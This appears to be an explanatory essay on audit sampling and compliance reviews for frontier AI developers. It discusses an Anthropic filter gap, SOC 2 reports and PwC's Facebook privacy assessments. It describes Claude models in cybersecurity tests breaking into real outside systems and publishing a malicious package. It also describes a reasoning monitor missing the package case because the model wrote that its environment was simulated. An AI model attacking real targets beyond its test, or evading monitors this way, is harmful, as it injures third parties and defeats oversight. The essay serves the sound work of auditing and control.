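| Flagged, red-teaming | 378 transcripts | 30 | 35 or more cases of misuse |
| Flagged, Anthropic's own teams | 757 transcripts | None reported | Nothing |
| Not flagged | Nearly all of the 133 million exchanges | None reported | Nothing |

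The limit of 35 comes from the same exact calculation as for the invented developer's 50 sign-offs. If 34 of the 378 transcripts contained misuse, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them 5.2% of the time. With 35, the figure falls to 4.8%. The 30 clean readings therefore rule out a misuse rate above about 9%, which is a weak result when a single case could matter. If only one transcript contained misuse, the readers had a 92% chance of missing it. They would have needed to read 360 transcripts, nearly all of them, for a 95% chance of finding it.

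Anthropic's staff should have read more of the red-teaming transcripts. The Next Web reports a footnote in which Anthropic says that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got hired at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Red-teamers have an innocent reason to ask dangerous questions, so real misuse would be harder to recognise in their transcripts than anywhere else. Yet staff read only 8% of these transcripts, while reading all of the group in which misuse would have stood out. Anthropic had just screened 133 million exchanges, so reading the other 348 transcripts would have been a modest addition.

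Sampling theory is even less useful for the conversations that the model did not flag. Neither The Next Web nor rud.is mentions anyone reading any of them, and without such a check there is no measure of how much misuse the screen missed. Suppose five conversations contained real misuse. If the model has a 90% chance of catching each one, it would miss all five once in 100,000 reviews. At 50% it would miss all five 3% of the time, and at 20%, 33% of the time. The flagged transcripts aren't enough to tell which catch rate is closest to the truth, because they contain only what the model caught.

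Anthropic had the material to estimate the screen's miss rate. Its red-teamers had presumably drawn dangerous biological content out of the models many times. Staff could collect conversations in which they knew this had happened and count how many the screen flagged. If it flagged 59 out of 59, the upper-bound formula would put its miss rate for that kind of conversation at no more than 5%. The miss rate for real misuse could be higher, because someone hiding their purpose would write more carefully than a red-teamer.

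### Why Anthropic thinks harm unlikely

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. One reason, besides the clean readings, is that most of the conversations were short. According to rud.is, the reasoning is that meaningful help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks, not a handful of exchanges.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that sustained use is the greater danger but thinks a single conversation could also help a lot. Someone who can already do most of the work may be stuck on only one or two steps, and one good answer might get them past those. How reassuring it is that the conversations were short therefore depends on whether weapon-makers need sustained help or only an answer or two, which counting transcripts cannot determine.

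Even if Anthropic is right that help takes weeks, conversation length is the wrong measure, because one person can hold many short conversations. The figures average about 2,660 exchanges per person over the eleven months, so sustained use was possible. To assess it, each person's conversations should be read together. Anthropic makes a similar argument elsewhere in the August report, where it explains why it wants to keep customer data for 30 days. As rud.is summarises it, the steps towards a biological weapon may each look harmless and reveal their purpose only when someone reads them in sequence. A screen that judges each transcript separately could miss such a sequence, and the published accounts do not describe any grouping by person.

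It is still quite likely that nothing bad happened, mainly because few people want to build a biological weapon and building one is hard. The review adds much less support, although the 62 transcripts most likely to reveal misuse by an outsider showed none.

Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low", one step higher than the rating it published at the time. The company also says that the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This inference is right, because one missing route is evidence that the list of routes is unreliable. thezvi concludes that if someone claimed to have got past the filters, there would be a good chance that they had used a route without any rather than tricked a working filter.

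### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

A few months after the filter gap closed, Anthropic had to search for a much rarer kind of failure. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into a simulated target. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

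Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. Four of the six runs were against the same organisation. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

Six runs in 141,006 is one in 23,501. A random sample of 60 runs has a chance of roughly 60 × 6 / 141,006, or 0.26%, of including at least one of the six. An auditor who drew such a sample would almost certainly have found none and reported an upper bound of 4.9% on the rate of such runs. That bound is correct, but it is also consistent with nearly 6,900 such runs.

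A bigger sample would not have been a sensible remedy. An auditor would need to read about 55,400 runs, or 39% of the total, for a 95% chance of including at least one of the six runs. A 95% chance of finding all three incidents would require reading about 137,400, because two of them consisted of a single run each.

An auditor could have found the cause with much less work by testing the environments instead of the runs. Whether a test environment is sealed depends on its configuration, which many runs can share. Trying to reach an outside address from each environment before using it would reveal an open connection on the first attempt. Anthropic also lists careful validation of all internet access paths before testing among the measures that could have helped. The break-ins were rare because they required both an open connection and a model that went on to attack a real target. Open connections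 must have been at least as common as break-ins, and were probably much more common.

Anthropic's review was also incomplete. It covered every run on its list, but the list was wrong, as it had been for the filters. In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that it had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and that the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs.

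The company then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million of them (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check that the filter review lacked, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four 5% of the time, so the result can't rule out a miss rate of just over half. These four may also be easier to detect than any that remain, since Anthropic's earlier searches had already found them.

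The office of US Rep. Casar criticised Anthropic in a letter for taking so long to detect the incidents. By Anthropic's own account, the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and its review began only after OpenAI's disclosure. The office also wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January incident strengthens the criticism because it went unnoticed for about seven months, and a review designed to find such incidents missed it.

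### When to review everything

Sampling can show whether failures exceed a level the auditor is willing to tolerate. It doesn't work when a single failure would change the conclusion, because an auditor has to examine 95% of the population, however large it is, to have a 95% chance of catching one bad instance.

A complete review is therefore necessary when one instance could cause serious harm, or when the tolerable rate is so low that the required sample approaches the whole population. People can review 50 sign-offs themselves, but they cannot read 141,006 test runs, given that the runs behind the known incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Software has to read the runs first, and the auditor then has to account for what it misses.

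Those misses may follow a pattern. Anthropic tested a new set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on the known incidents. The monitors missed the incident the company found most concerning, in which a model published a malicious software package on a public site. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify its actions as harmless. A second monitor that reads the same reasoning might well make the same mistake, so adding one would help less than if the two monitors' errors were independent. Records that the model did not write, such as network logs, are a better second source.

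Random sampling is still useful for checking the software, but only for common misses. If staff read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the initial scan did not pass on and found no incidents, the upper bound on the share missed would be 0.1%, or about 470,000 transcripts. To learn whether the scan catches rare incidents, staff would have to plant known examples, written in varied ways by people who did not design the scan, and count how many it finds.

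## Proposed compliance reviews of frontier safety frameworks

Anthropic carried out those searches itself and decided what to publish about them. In May 2025, Homewood and colleagues proposed third-party compliance reviews, in which an independent firm assesses whether a developer follows its own safety framework. A separate adequacy review would assess whether the framework would keep risk low if everyone followed it.

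The reviewer first has to turn the framework into criteria that can be checked. The easiest way is to grade each commitment as the company wrote it, using either pass/fail or a scale such as "compliant", "partially compliant" and "noncompliant". Outsiders can easily follow these grades, but two reviewers may read a vague commitment differently.

Building a control framework takes more work. The company, or a firm it hires, lists the objectives the company must meet to keep each commitment. It then identifies the controls that already serve each objective, designs any that are missing, and puts them in place before the review begins. The reviewer tests a random sample of controls for each objective and notes deviations and uncertainty in the report.

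The third option is to rate each process on a five-level maturity scale that runs from "reactive" to "optimized". Companies usually aim for the third level, at which staff consistently follow a fully defined process. Homewood and colleagues think this scale probably goes beyond a compliance review, which needs only the one level that counts as compliance.

### Four sound controls and one failing one

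The mock rubric by Homewood and colleagues covers one objective, keeping a safety case accurate after release. The reviewer marks each of its five controls "yes" or "no" under the heading "implemented". The rubric has no box for grading the objective itself and no rule for deriving that grade from the five answers. It also does not specify how many instances of a control the reviewer should examine, or how many deviations turn a "yes" into a "no".

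Suppose four controls are sound and the fifth, the escalation protocol for the on-call engineer, fails. The reviewer has to supply the missing rule, and the grade depends on which one they choose:

| Rule for the objective | Grade with one failure in five |
|---|---|
| Every control must pass | Fail |
| Most controls must pass | Pass |
| Average of the controls | 80% |
| "Partially compliant" for any mixture of results | Partially compliant, as it would be with four failures |
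| Every control named beforehand as critical must pass | Fail if escalation is on that list, otherwise pass |

Under the majority rule or the average, four sound controls can outweigh a serious failure, which would be a mistake here. The designated monitors, the user feedback and the quarterly review can all reveal that the safety case is out of date, but an engineer who learns of it at night has no working way to alert anyone with the authority to act. If the only failing control were the check-in meeting after each release, the score would still be four out of five, but the damage would be smaller because the monitors and the quarterly review can catch some of the same problems.

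An average also depends on how finely the company divides its controls. If it splits each of the four sound controls into three, the objective scores 12 out of 13, or 92%, even though the company's practices haven't changed.

Testing only a random sample of controls also makes the score depend on which controls are drawn. If the reviewer draws two of the five, there is a 60% chance that both are sound and the objective scores 100%. Otherwise it scores 50%. Over many reviews the average would be the correct 80%, but no single review could produce that figure. If the reviewer draws three, there is a 40% chance that the objective scores 100%. Otherwise it scores 67%.

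The score also depends on how a reviewer interprets "implemented". The hypothetical developer has a biosecurity specialist, a sign-off form and a rule that she must sign it, so a reviewer could mark all 12 steps of its release procedure "yes". A reviewer who allows no deviations would mark 11 steps "yes", or 92%. Neither score shows that the sign-off was missing from 24% of releases.

Homewood and colleagues come closest to a rule that passes cannot offset a failure when they discuss what should follow a bad result. Before the review, a company could name "key areas" and the actions it will delay, such as a public release, until it complies in those areas, regardless of passes elsewhere. But they also let the company decide where it is noncompliant using only the findings it agrees with. A developer in a hurry could then dismiss the one finding blocking a release. It would be safer to let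 the reviewer's finding stand unless the company persuades the board, in writing, that it is wrong.

### Benefits and costs

Homewood and colleagues expect compliance reviews to improve compliance, partly because research on auditing has found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. The results would give boards, governments and customers better evidence than the company's word. Some developers define acceptable risk relative to what their competitors have released, so a review showing that a rival is keeping its safeguards in place could reduce the pressure to release untested models.

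Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may temporarily change their practices around a scheduled review. If they do, and the reviewer tests only that period, the pass rate will overstate compliance for the year. Sampling records from the whole year largely avoids this, as long as nobody can alter the records afterwards.

One drawback of compliance reviews is that reviewers may see details of security systems that would help a thief. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. Reviews also take up the time of managers, lawyers and engineers. A reviewer who wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient, and a wrong finding of compliance creates false confidence. Some commitments are so vague that almost any conduct satisfies them. Other industries have partial remedies for most of these problems,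 such as logging every file the reviewer opens or hiring a firm that sells the company no other services.

A single firm with all the necessary expertise is harder to find. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms highly for compliance work but low for knowledge of AI, and give firms that evaluate AI models the opposite ratings. They therefore suggest that an accounting firm lead the review and subcontract an evaluation firm. This arrangement also seems sensible for sampling, since the accountants know how to draw the sample and the evaluators can tell whether a test in it was done properly.

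The amount a review can establish depends most on access. Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers:

- Structural: organisation charts, board minutes and public statements.
- Procedural: written procedures, internal reports and approval emails.
- Operational: staff interviews, walkthroughs and internal messages.
- Technical: system logs, evaluation results and access to the models.

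Their "minimalist" review uses only structural evidence, grades the framework as written, and ends with a public acknowledgement that the review took place. They think a leading developer could manage this for its first review. But a reviewer with only board minutes and organisation charts has no list of releases to sample from, and so can establish that the company has appointed a responsible officer, but almost nothing about how often that officer signed off on releases. The "more ambitious" version adds procedural documents and interviews, the minimum a reviewer needs to test whether people follow a procedure.

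### Auditors inside the company

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues published a design for a check carried out by a company's internal auditors, who report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they examine. The auditors may be employees, outside contractors or a mixture, and under professional standards they have access to whatever records and people they need.

The design covers three layers. At the model level, auditors test whether capability evaluations and filters give reliable results. At the system level, they test whether monitoring, access controls and incident response work in live operation. At the governance level, they test whether the right people make decisions with the right information. The missing biosecurity signature is a governance failure, while the gap in Anthropic's filters was a system failure.

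An audit of one layer can miss failures in another. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company that suffered a large data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, and auditors who sampled its governance documents could have passed every one. But the company left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers used them.

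How long a finding stays useful also varies by layer. Lines of authority change slowly, but new ways around a model's filters can quickly make a test result obsolete. In most industries, internal auditors examine high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk ones every two to three years. Gomez and colleagues put major AI model releases at roughly one every 110 days, so about three would fall between annual audits. They propose keeping the annual audit as a baseline and adding more frequent audits of the riskiest areas, rapid reviews lasting six to eight weeks after an unexpected event, and continuous automated checks. Where a log records whether staff carried out a step, an automated check can cover every instance and make sampling unnecessary, though someone then has to audit the checking software.

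Gomez and colleagues distinguish "reasonable" from "limited" assurance and link the difference to auditors' access. Without operational evidence, auditors can judge only whether a control is well designed. If a company withholds the technical evidence, auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain how the restriction affects their conclusions.

Example tests for these reviews include checking whether any release went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns, whether the model that staff tested is identical to the one released, and whether there are documented cases in which the framework stopped or changed a decision. One such case shows that the framework can constrain the company, but not how often it should have stopped a release and failed to.

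The example finding in their audit report describes a single fault, the deletion of conversation records before anyone could investigate an incident. It includes a severity rating of "medium", a recommended remedy and a named owner. There is no overall score that could hide the failure. But the finding omits how often the fault occurred. A board would need to know whether the auditors found it in two incidents out of three or two out of 90, because two out of three would suggest that the company can hardly investigate anything.

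Internal auditors can see more than external auditors, but people outside the company have less reason to believe them. *Frontier AI Auditing* classes internal audit alone as not independent enough for credible assurance. Gomez and colleagues accept that people may see it as the company checking its own work, and favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The company could then restrict its most sensitive material to the internal auditors, while the outside specialists relied on checklists and validated answers.

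### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor was able to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, for this purpose:

| Level | Access | Example of a claim | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions, some internal documents, the company's written statements | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
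| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Staff followed the release gate for this deployment | Problems in areas outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; any system, process or decision, with major decisions reviewed as they happen | The company made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
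| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company complied, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, it described AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice and the top two levels as not yet feasible. It estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels several million dollars a year.

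AAL-1 is too low for a compliance review because an auditor at that level cannot detect whether staff follow the documented procedures. Sampling becomes useful at AAL-2, where auditors can read release checklists and decision records and rerun a sample of the company's evaluations to check whether staff ran them as described.

The sample AAL-2 claim about the release gate is a proper conclusion about one deployment, but a careless reader could easily take it as a statement about the company's usual practice. By the formula used for the invented developer, the upper bound on the deviation rate is still 95% after one deployment with no deviations.

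At AAL-2, auditors also assume that the areas they sampled are representative. Drawing instances at random justifies this assumption for the list they were drawn from, but not for systems outside it. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls one way this assumption can fail "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a well-controlled flagship product and misses a riskier system elsewhere in the company. Anthropic's contractor platforms closely fit this description.

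An assurance level is therefore different from a statistical confidence level. An auditor at AAL-1 could test 299 instances from a company-supplied list, find no deviations, and calculate a 1% upper bound on the deviation rate at 95% confidence. If the company left awkward cases off the list, the calculation would still be correct, but it would not support a conclusion about all instances. The greater access at higher levels gives the auditor grounds for trusting the list. For the highest levels, the proposal adds random sampling of logs to help detect whether a company has withheld or altered information.

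An audit report under this proposal would contain the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions and any reservations, the reasoning, recommendations and, where confidentiality allows, detailed documentation. The auditor would also have to list what the audit left out and give the reasons, such as irrelevance, limited resources or denied access. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditor would draw an adverse inference. Boards and some regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

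The list of contents doesn't specifically include the population size, the selection method or the number of deviations. An auditor could report them under reasoning or documentation, but the public summary only has to contain scope, level and conclusions. If it contained only those, a reader couldn't tell whether the auditor had found no deviations in one release or in 50.

### Percentage scores for published frameworks

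*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers. The scores are percentages, which readers could mistake for pass rates.

The researchers judged each framework against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully it covers the subject. A bare mention scores 10%, and a structured approach with important gaps scores 50%. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and averaged them within four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance. Each area makes up a quarter of the overall score.

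Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best treatment of each criterion from the 12 frameworks would score 54%.

Stelling and colleagues based Anthropic's 34% score only on its documents, so it doesn't measure how many of its promises the company kept. They warn that a company may do more than it writes down or less than it promises. For example, they report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. That omission would lower a pass rate for conduct, but it doesn't change the score for xAI's document.

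A company's document score and pass rate can move in opposite directions. If the company replaces "we will consult outside experts before each release" with "we may consult outside experts", its document score falls, but its pass rate may rise because releases without a consultation no longer count as deviations. Comparing pass rates between companies or years therefore requires checking whether the commitments were equally demanding. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification.

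An overall score can hide a weak area. xAI and NVIDIA both score 16% overall, but in risk treatment, which covers safeguards, xAI scores 5% and NVIDIA 14%. Stelling and colleagues publish the scores for all four areas and explain the score on each criterion, so readers can see this difference. A published pass rate should come with the same detail.

### Anthropic's commitment to outside reviews

According to Homewood and colleagues, two developers, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews by May 2025. Anthropic kept this commitment in its policy when it completely rewrote the document in February 2026. Version 3.4 still provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its procedures.

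Anthropic added a second kind of review in April 2026. Version 3.2 authorised the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's governing bodies, to request outside reviews of risk reports. It also gave the trust the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers, which makes it harder for managers to pick lenient ones. A review of a risk report can examine the reasoning behind a risk rating, whereas a procedural review checks whether staff took the required steps.

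Anthropic's policy page, as updated on 26 May 2026, contains no results from an outside compliance review. If reviews had been yearly since May 2025, at least one would have been due by then. The company may have published results elsewhere or received them privately. The options that Homewood and colleagues describe include commissioning a review and keeping its findings confidential.

The page does contain Anthropic's own review from October 2024. Besides the late evaluations, it lists three shortfalls. Staff had replaced the placeholder tasks in a test of model autonomy without changing the policy, although an ambiguous passage may have required a change. Some evaluations did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as taking the best of several attempts. Evaluations in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required, because the company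 could not confidently predict that margin with its methods.

Anthropic did not say how many requirements it checked, so readers cannot calculate a pass rate from this list. But an outsider can learn more from the descriptions than from a figure such as 95%, because the shortfalls differ in kind. The evaluations were late under any reading of the three-month interval, while the replaced tasks count as a deviation only under one reading of the policy.

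For three of the four shortfalls, Anthropic's response included changing the policy. Each change may have been reasonable, and the company explained its reasons publicly. But the developer writes the standard it will be reviewed against. A reviewer should therefore apply the wording in force at the time of the conduct and report any deviation from it, even if a later version permits the same conduct.

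Frequent revisions make compliance reviews laborious. An annual review covering June 2025 to May 2026 would have to apply five versions of Anthropic's policy, two of which were in force for only 27 days each. The reviewer would need to match each instance to the version that governed it, and some commitments would have been in force too briefly to produce more than one or two instances.

### Full compliance with an inadequate framework

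The main objection to these reviews is that a company can follow its procedures perfectly and still run a high risk. The framework scores lend this objection some support, because all 12 developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept. A reviewer could therefore find full compliance and still be unable to say how much risk the company's framework allows. Reviews might also do harm if managers focus on steps that a reviewer can count, or if the public takes "compliant" to mean "safe".

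Homewood and colleagues reply that a compliance review checks only whether a company follows its safety framework, and that an adequacy review must assess whether the framework is good enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and proposes that the same auditors judge a company's practices against regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies. It acknowledges the danger of box-ticking and recommends fixed goals, with methods that auditors can change as the technology does.

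The broader audit is better in principle, but it depends on standards that mostly don't exist yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* itself notes that there is no universally accepted, sufficiently detailed set of criteria for auditing frontier AI. But a reviewer can already check whether a named officer signed before each release. Waiting for agreement on what counts as adequate would leave failures such as a missing or late signature undiscovered.

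Risk judgements also depend on facts about procedure. Whether Anthropic's biological-weapons filters ran on every route is a procedural question, and the answer led the company to raise its risk rating for February 2026. A compliance review could have shown that part of the basis for the original rating was false, but it could not have shown that the rating was right.

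## Accountants' reports on controls: SOC 2 and the Facebook privacy assessments

Accountants already carry out a kind of compliance review for companies that store or process other firms' data. The customers can't all inspect the company themselves, so one independent accountant tests its controls and writes a report that every customer can use. A common format is SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2), designed by the AICPA. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how the controls operated over a period, often a year, so the accountant has to test instances from that period. Both are attestation reports, in which the accountant gives an opinion on the managers' statements about the controls.

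AI developers also commission outside reports on their security. Anthropic writes on its Transparency Hub (updated July 2026) that independent assessors evaluate its cybersecurity and that the attestation documents are available on its Trust Center. Its summary of those measures does not name the type of report. The Cloud Security Alliance, in *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), advises auditors to obtain an AI developer's SOC 2 Type 2 report, if there is one, and to confirm that it covers training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure.

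Checking the scope of a SOC 2 report matters because the AICPA designed SOC 2 for ordinary information systems. Its criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. An accountant could issue a clean report on who can log in to a developer's servers without examining any biosecurity sign-offs.

### The parts of a SOC 2 report

QuesTek (2026), which makes software for designing materials, has published its Type 2 report for the year to 28 February 2026. A report of this kind usually has five parts:

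- The auditor's report. The accountant names the system, the period and the criteria, and gives an opinion.
- Management's statement. The managers assert that their description of the system is accurate and that the controls were well designed and worked throughout the period.
- The description. The company describes its service, staff, software and controls. The AICPA publishes criteria for what it has to cover, and the auditors of both QuesTek and the software company Uplevel used them.
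- The tests. A table lists each control, what the auditor did to test it and what the auditor found.
- Other information. The company can add material on which the auditor gives no opinion. QuesTek used this part to respond to the exceptions its auditor had noted.

The AICPA's criteria set out what a company must achieve, but the company chooses the controls it uses to achieve it. The Mango (2026) report, for example, lists the controls under the heading "control activities specified by the service organization". An auditor can object that the chosen controls are too weak to meet a criterion, but otherwise tests the controls the company has written down.

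If the invented developer put its release procedure through such an examination, part of the table might look like this:

| Control | Auditor's test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The biosecurity specialist signs before each release | Inspected the records of 25 of the 50 releases | Exception: 6 of the 25 had no signature |
| The risk team delivers a written assessment before each release | Inspected the assessments for 25 of the 50 releases | No exceptions |
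| Engineers withdraw a model within an hour of a severe incident | Inspected the incident log | No severe incident occurred, so the auditor did not test the control's operation |

This format solves one of the problems with pooled samples. Each control has its own result, so the failing sign-off is not hidden in an overall pass rate. The format helps only if the tests are good. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, warns that generic descriptions of tests or heavy reliance on inquiry may indicate shallow work. KPMG sells these examinations and has an interest in making cheaper rivals look careless, but the PCAOB also has a low opinion of inquiry.

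Many companies now use software to collect the evidence. In a later paper, KPMG cautions that this software may confirm that a control exists without addressing whether it is effective. For example, a daily check that the developer's release form has a box for the specialist's signature would not show that she tried the filters before signing.

### How an exception affects the opinion

An auditor can note exceptions and still give a clean opinion, and no fixed number of exceptions makes a control fail. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, auditors weigh the effect of the exceptions individually and together before deciding whether to modify the opinion.

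The auditor would start with the cause of the six missing signatures. The specialist was traveling, which makes the failure systematic because it will happen again on her next trip. The procedure's design is also at fault because it provides no deputy. If a computer failure in a single week had caused all six omissions, the auditor might treat the problem as isolated after checking the other releases from that week.

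Next, the auditor would look for a compensating control, another control that deals with the same risk. For example, the developer might also run an automated test that sends known dangerous requests to every new version and blocks the release if the filters let any through. That test could make up for the missing signatures, provided the auditor also checks that it worked, particularly on the releases that nobody signed. A senior manager's approval would not compensate if the manager never looked at the filters.

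The auditor then chooses among four kinds of opinion:

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it |
|---|---|
| Unqualified, or clean | The controls gave reasonable assurance of meeting the criteria, whether or not there were minor exceptions |
| Qualified | There was a serious failure, but it affected only part of what the auditor examined |
| Adverse | Failures were serious and so widespread that nobody should rely on the controls as a whole |
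| Disclaimer | The auditor could not obtain enough evidence to give an opinion |

For the last case, the AICPA's guide to SOC 2 includes an *Illustrative Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination* in which the auditor disclaims an opinion because of a scope limitation. Unless the automated test proves sound, the hypothetical developer should get a qualified opinion or worse, because a quarter of its releases would have gone out without a check on the biological safeguards.

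When a control had no occasion to operate, auditors usually say so in the table and give no result, as with the withdrawal above. They need evidence that no occasion arose, as they do for any step marked "not applicable", because a developer that ignored a severe incident would also have no withdrawals on file. A clean opinion on the other controls is not evidence that a withdrawal would work. Clinical auditors have had to work out how such cases should count in a pass rate.

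### What a clean SOC 2 report can leave out

Suppliers, which accountants call subservice organisations, may do much of a company's work. Prog Leasing (2026), a company that leases goods to consumers, devotes four pages of its report to them. A company can include its suppliers' controls in the examination, or it can leave them out and name the suppliers, in which case readers need the suppliers' own reports. For an AI developer, the omitted suppliers might include the vendors who hire and vet contractors, which was a weak point in Anthropic's case.

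The same reports list complementary user entity controls, which are steps customers must take for the company's own controls to work. An AI developer might let approved customers turn off a filter and decide which of their employees can use the unfiltered model. The developer's controls could then all pass testing even if a customer gave access to anyone who asked.

Deloitte advises readers to check whether the report covers the services, systems and locations they depend on, whether the period it covers leaves a gap, and whether the auditor tested the remedy for each exception. These checks require the full report, which companies normally give to customers and business partners under a confidentiality agreement, although a few, such as QuesTek, put it online. The public more often sees a logo or a sentence on the company's website. A company can claim that it "has a SOC 2 report" without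 disclosing that the report contains a qualified opinion and a page of exceptions.

### PwC's clean opinions on Facebook

Between 2013 and 2017, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) gave Facebook three clean opinions on its privacy controls. PwC's reports were similar in structure to SOC 2 reports. Government investigations later produced an unusual amount of evidence about what was happening at Facebook during those years.

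The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered the assessments after accusing Facebook of misleading users who thought only their friends could see their information. When someone installed an app, Facebook also gave the app's developer data about that person's friends. Facebook settled, and the order became final in August 2012. It required Facebook to have a comprehensive privacy programme and to obtain independent assessments, the first after about six months and then one every two years.

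The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) quotes the terms of the Facebook privacy assessments. The quoted terms required the assessor to describe Facebook's privacy controls, explain how they suited the company, explain how they met the order's requirements, and certify that they were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance". These four duties did not include listing weaknesses.

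PwC used almost exactly those words. In its first report, covering the 180 days to 11 February 2013, PwC concluded that the controls were operating with sufficient effectiveness, "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion". CBS News quotes the same conclusion from the report covering February 2015 to February 2017. The redacted version of that report, made public in 2018, lists PwC's methods as inquiry, observation and inspection or examination. It does not mention re-performance, which the PCAOB ranks as the strongest of the four methods.

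By 2015 the programme consisted of nine assertions supported by 61 controls, according to a letter from Facebook to the FTC that became public in 2018. The public could read PwC's overall conclusion but not how each control had performed. Fortune (2019) found dozens of blank pages in the three released reports, and the missing material included test results. The FTC decided what to withhold, but said in a court filing that it had first discussed the redactions with Facebook and PwC (FTC, 2019).

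According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, even the first clean opinion came with a caveat about device makers, some of which could retrieve data about users' friends who thought they had blocked such sharing. Facebook says this was legal because the order made an exception for "service providers". Someone who read only PwC's overall conclusion would not have known about the caveat.

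### What the government alleged about the same years

In July 2019 the Department of Justice sued Facebook on the FTC's behalf, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the case. The allegations were therefore never tested at trial. Several of them concern the two years covered by PwC's 2017 report.

Facebook had announced that from April 2015 app developers could no longer collect data about users' friends. According to the Department of Justice, Facebook privately let dozens of "whitelisted" developers continue, some until June 2018. It also did not generally screen developers before giving them access to data. Developers ticked a box to accept Facebook's policies, and an automated tool checked that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but Facebook did not review the policy's contents.

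Facebook relied instead on punishing developers who broke the rules. The government alleged that Facebook did so inconsistently, and that it considered how much money a developer brought in when deciding how severely and quickly to punish them. Facebook did not tell PwC about this practice.

Facebook also learned of the best-known misuse of the data during this period. A researcher had improperly sold information related to tens of millions of users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The SEC (2019), the US securities regulator, alleged that Facebook knew of this by December 2015. CBS News could not tell from the released report whether Facebook had informed PwC.

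An assessor could have found each of these practices, but in most cases not by testing whether Facebook's stated control operated:

| Alleged practice | Result of testing the stated control | Test that could have exposed the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviewed apps' privacy policies | The tool checks the link, so the control passes | Read the policies of a few apps and compare them with Facebook's rules |
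| Punishments depended on a developer's financial value | Facebook punished violators, so the control may pass | Compare punishments for similar violations by large and small partners |
| Whitelisted developers kept access to friends' data | Access is closed for nearly all apps, so a sample passes | List every app that still received such data after April 2015 |

### Why PwC's opinion was clean

PwC's scope was narrow in at least one respect. According to emails obtained by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, FTC staff objected that PwC's 2015 report did not demonstrate whether and how Facebook had dealt with the effect of its acquisitions on the privacy programme. Staff expressed similar concerns in 2017 (EPIC, 2018).

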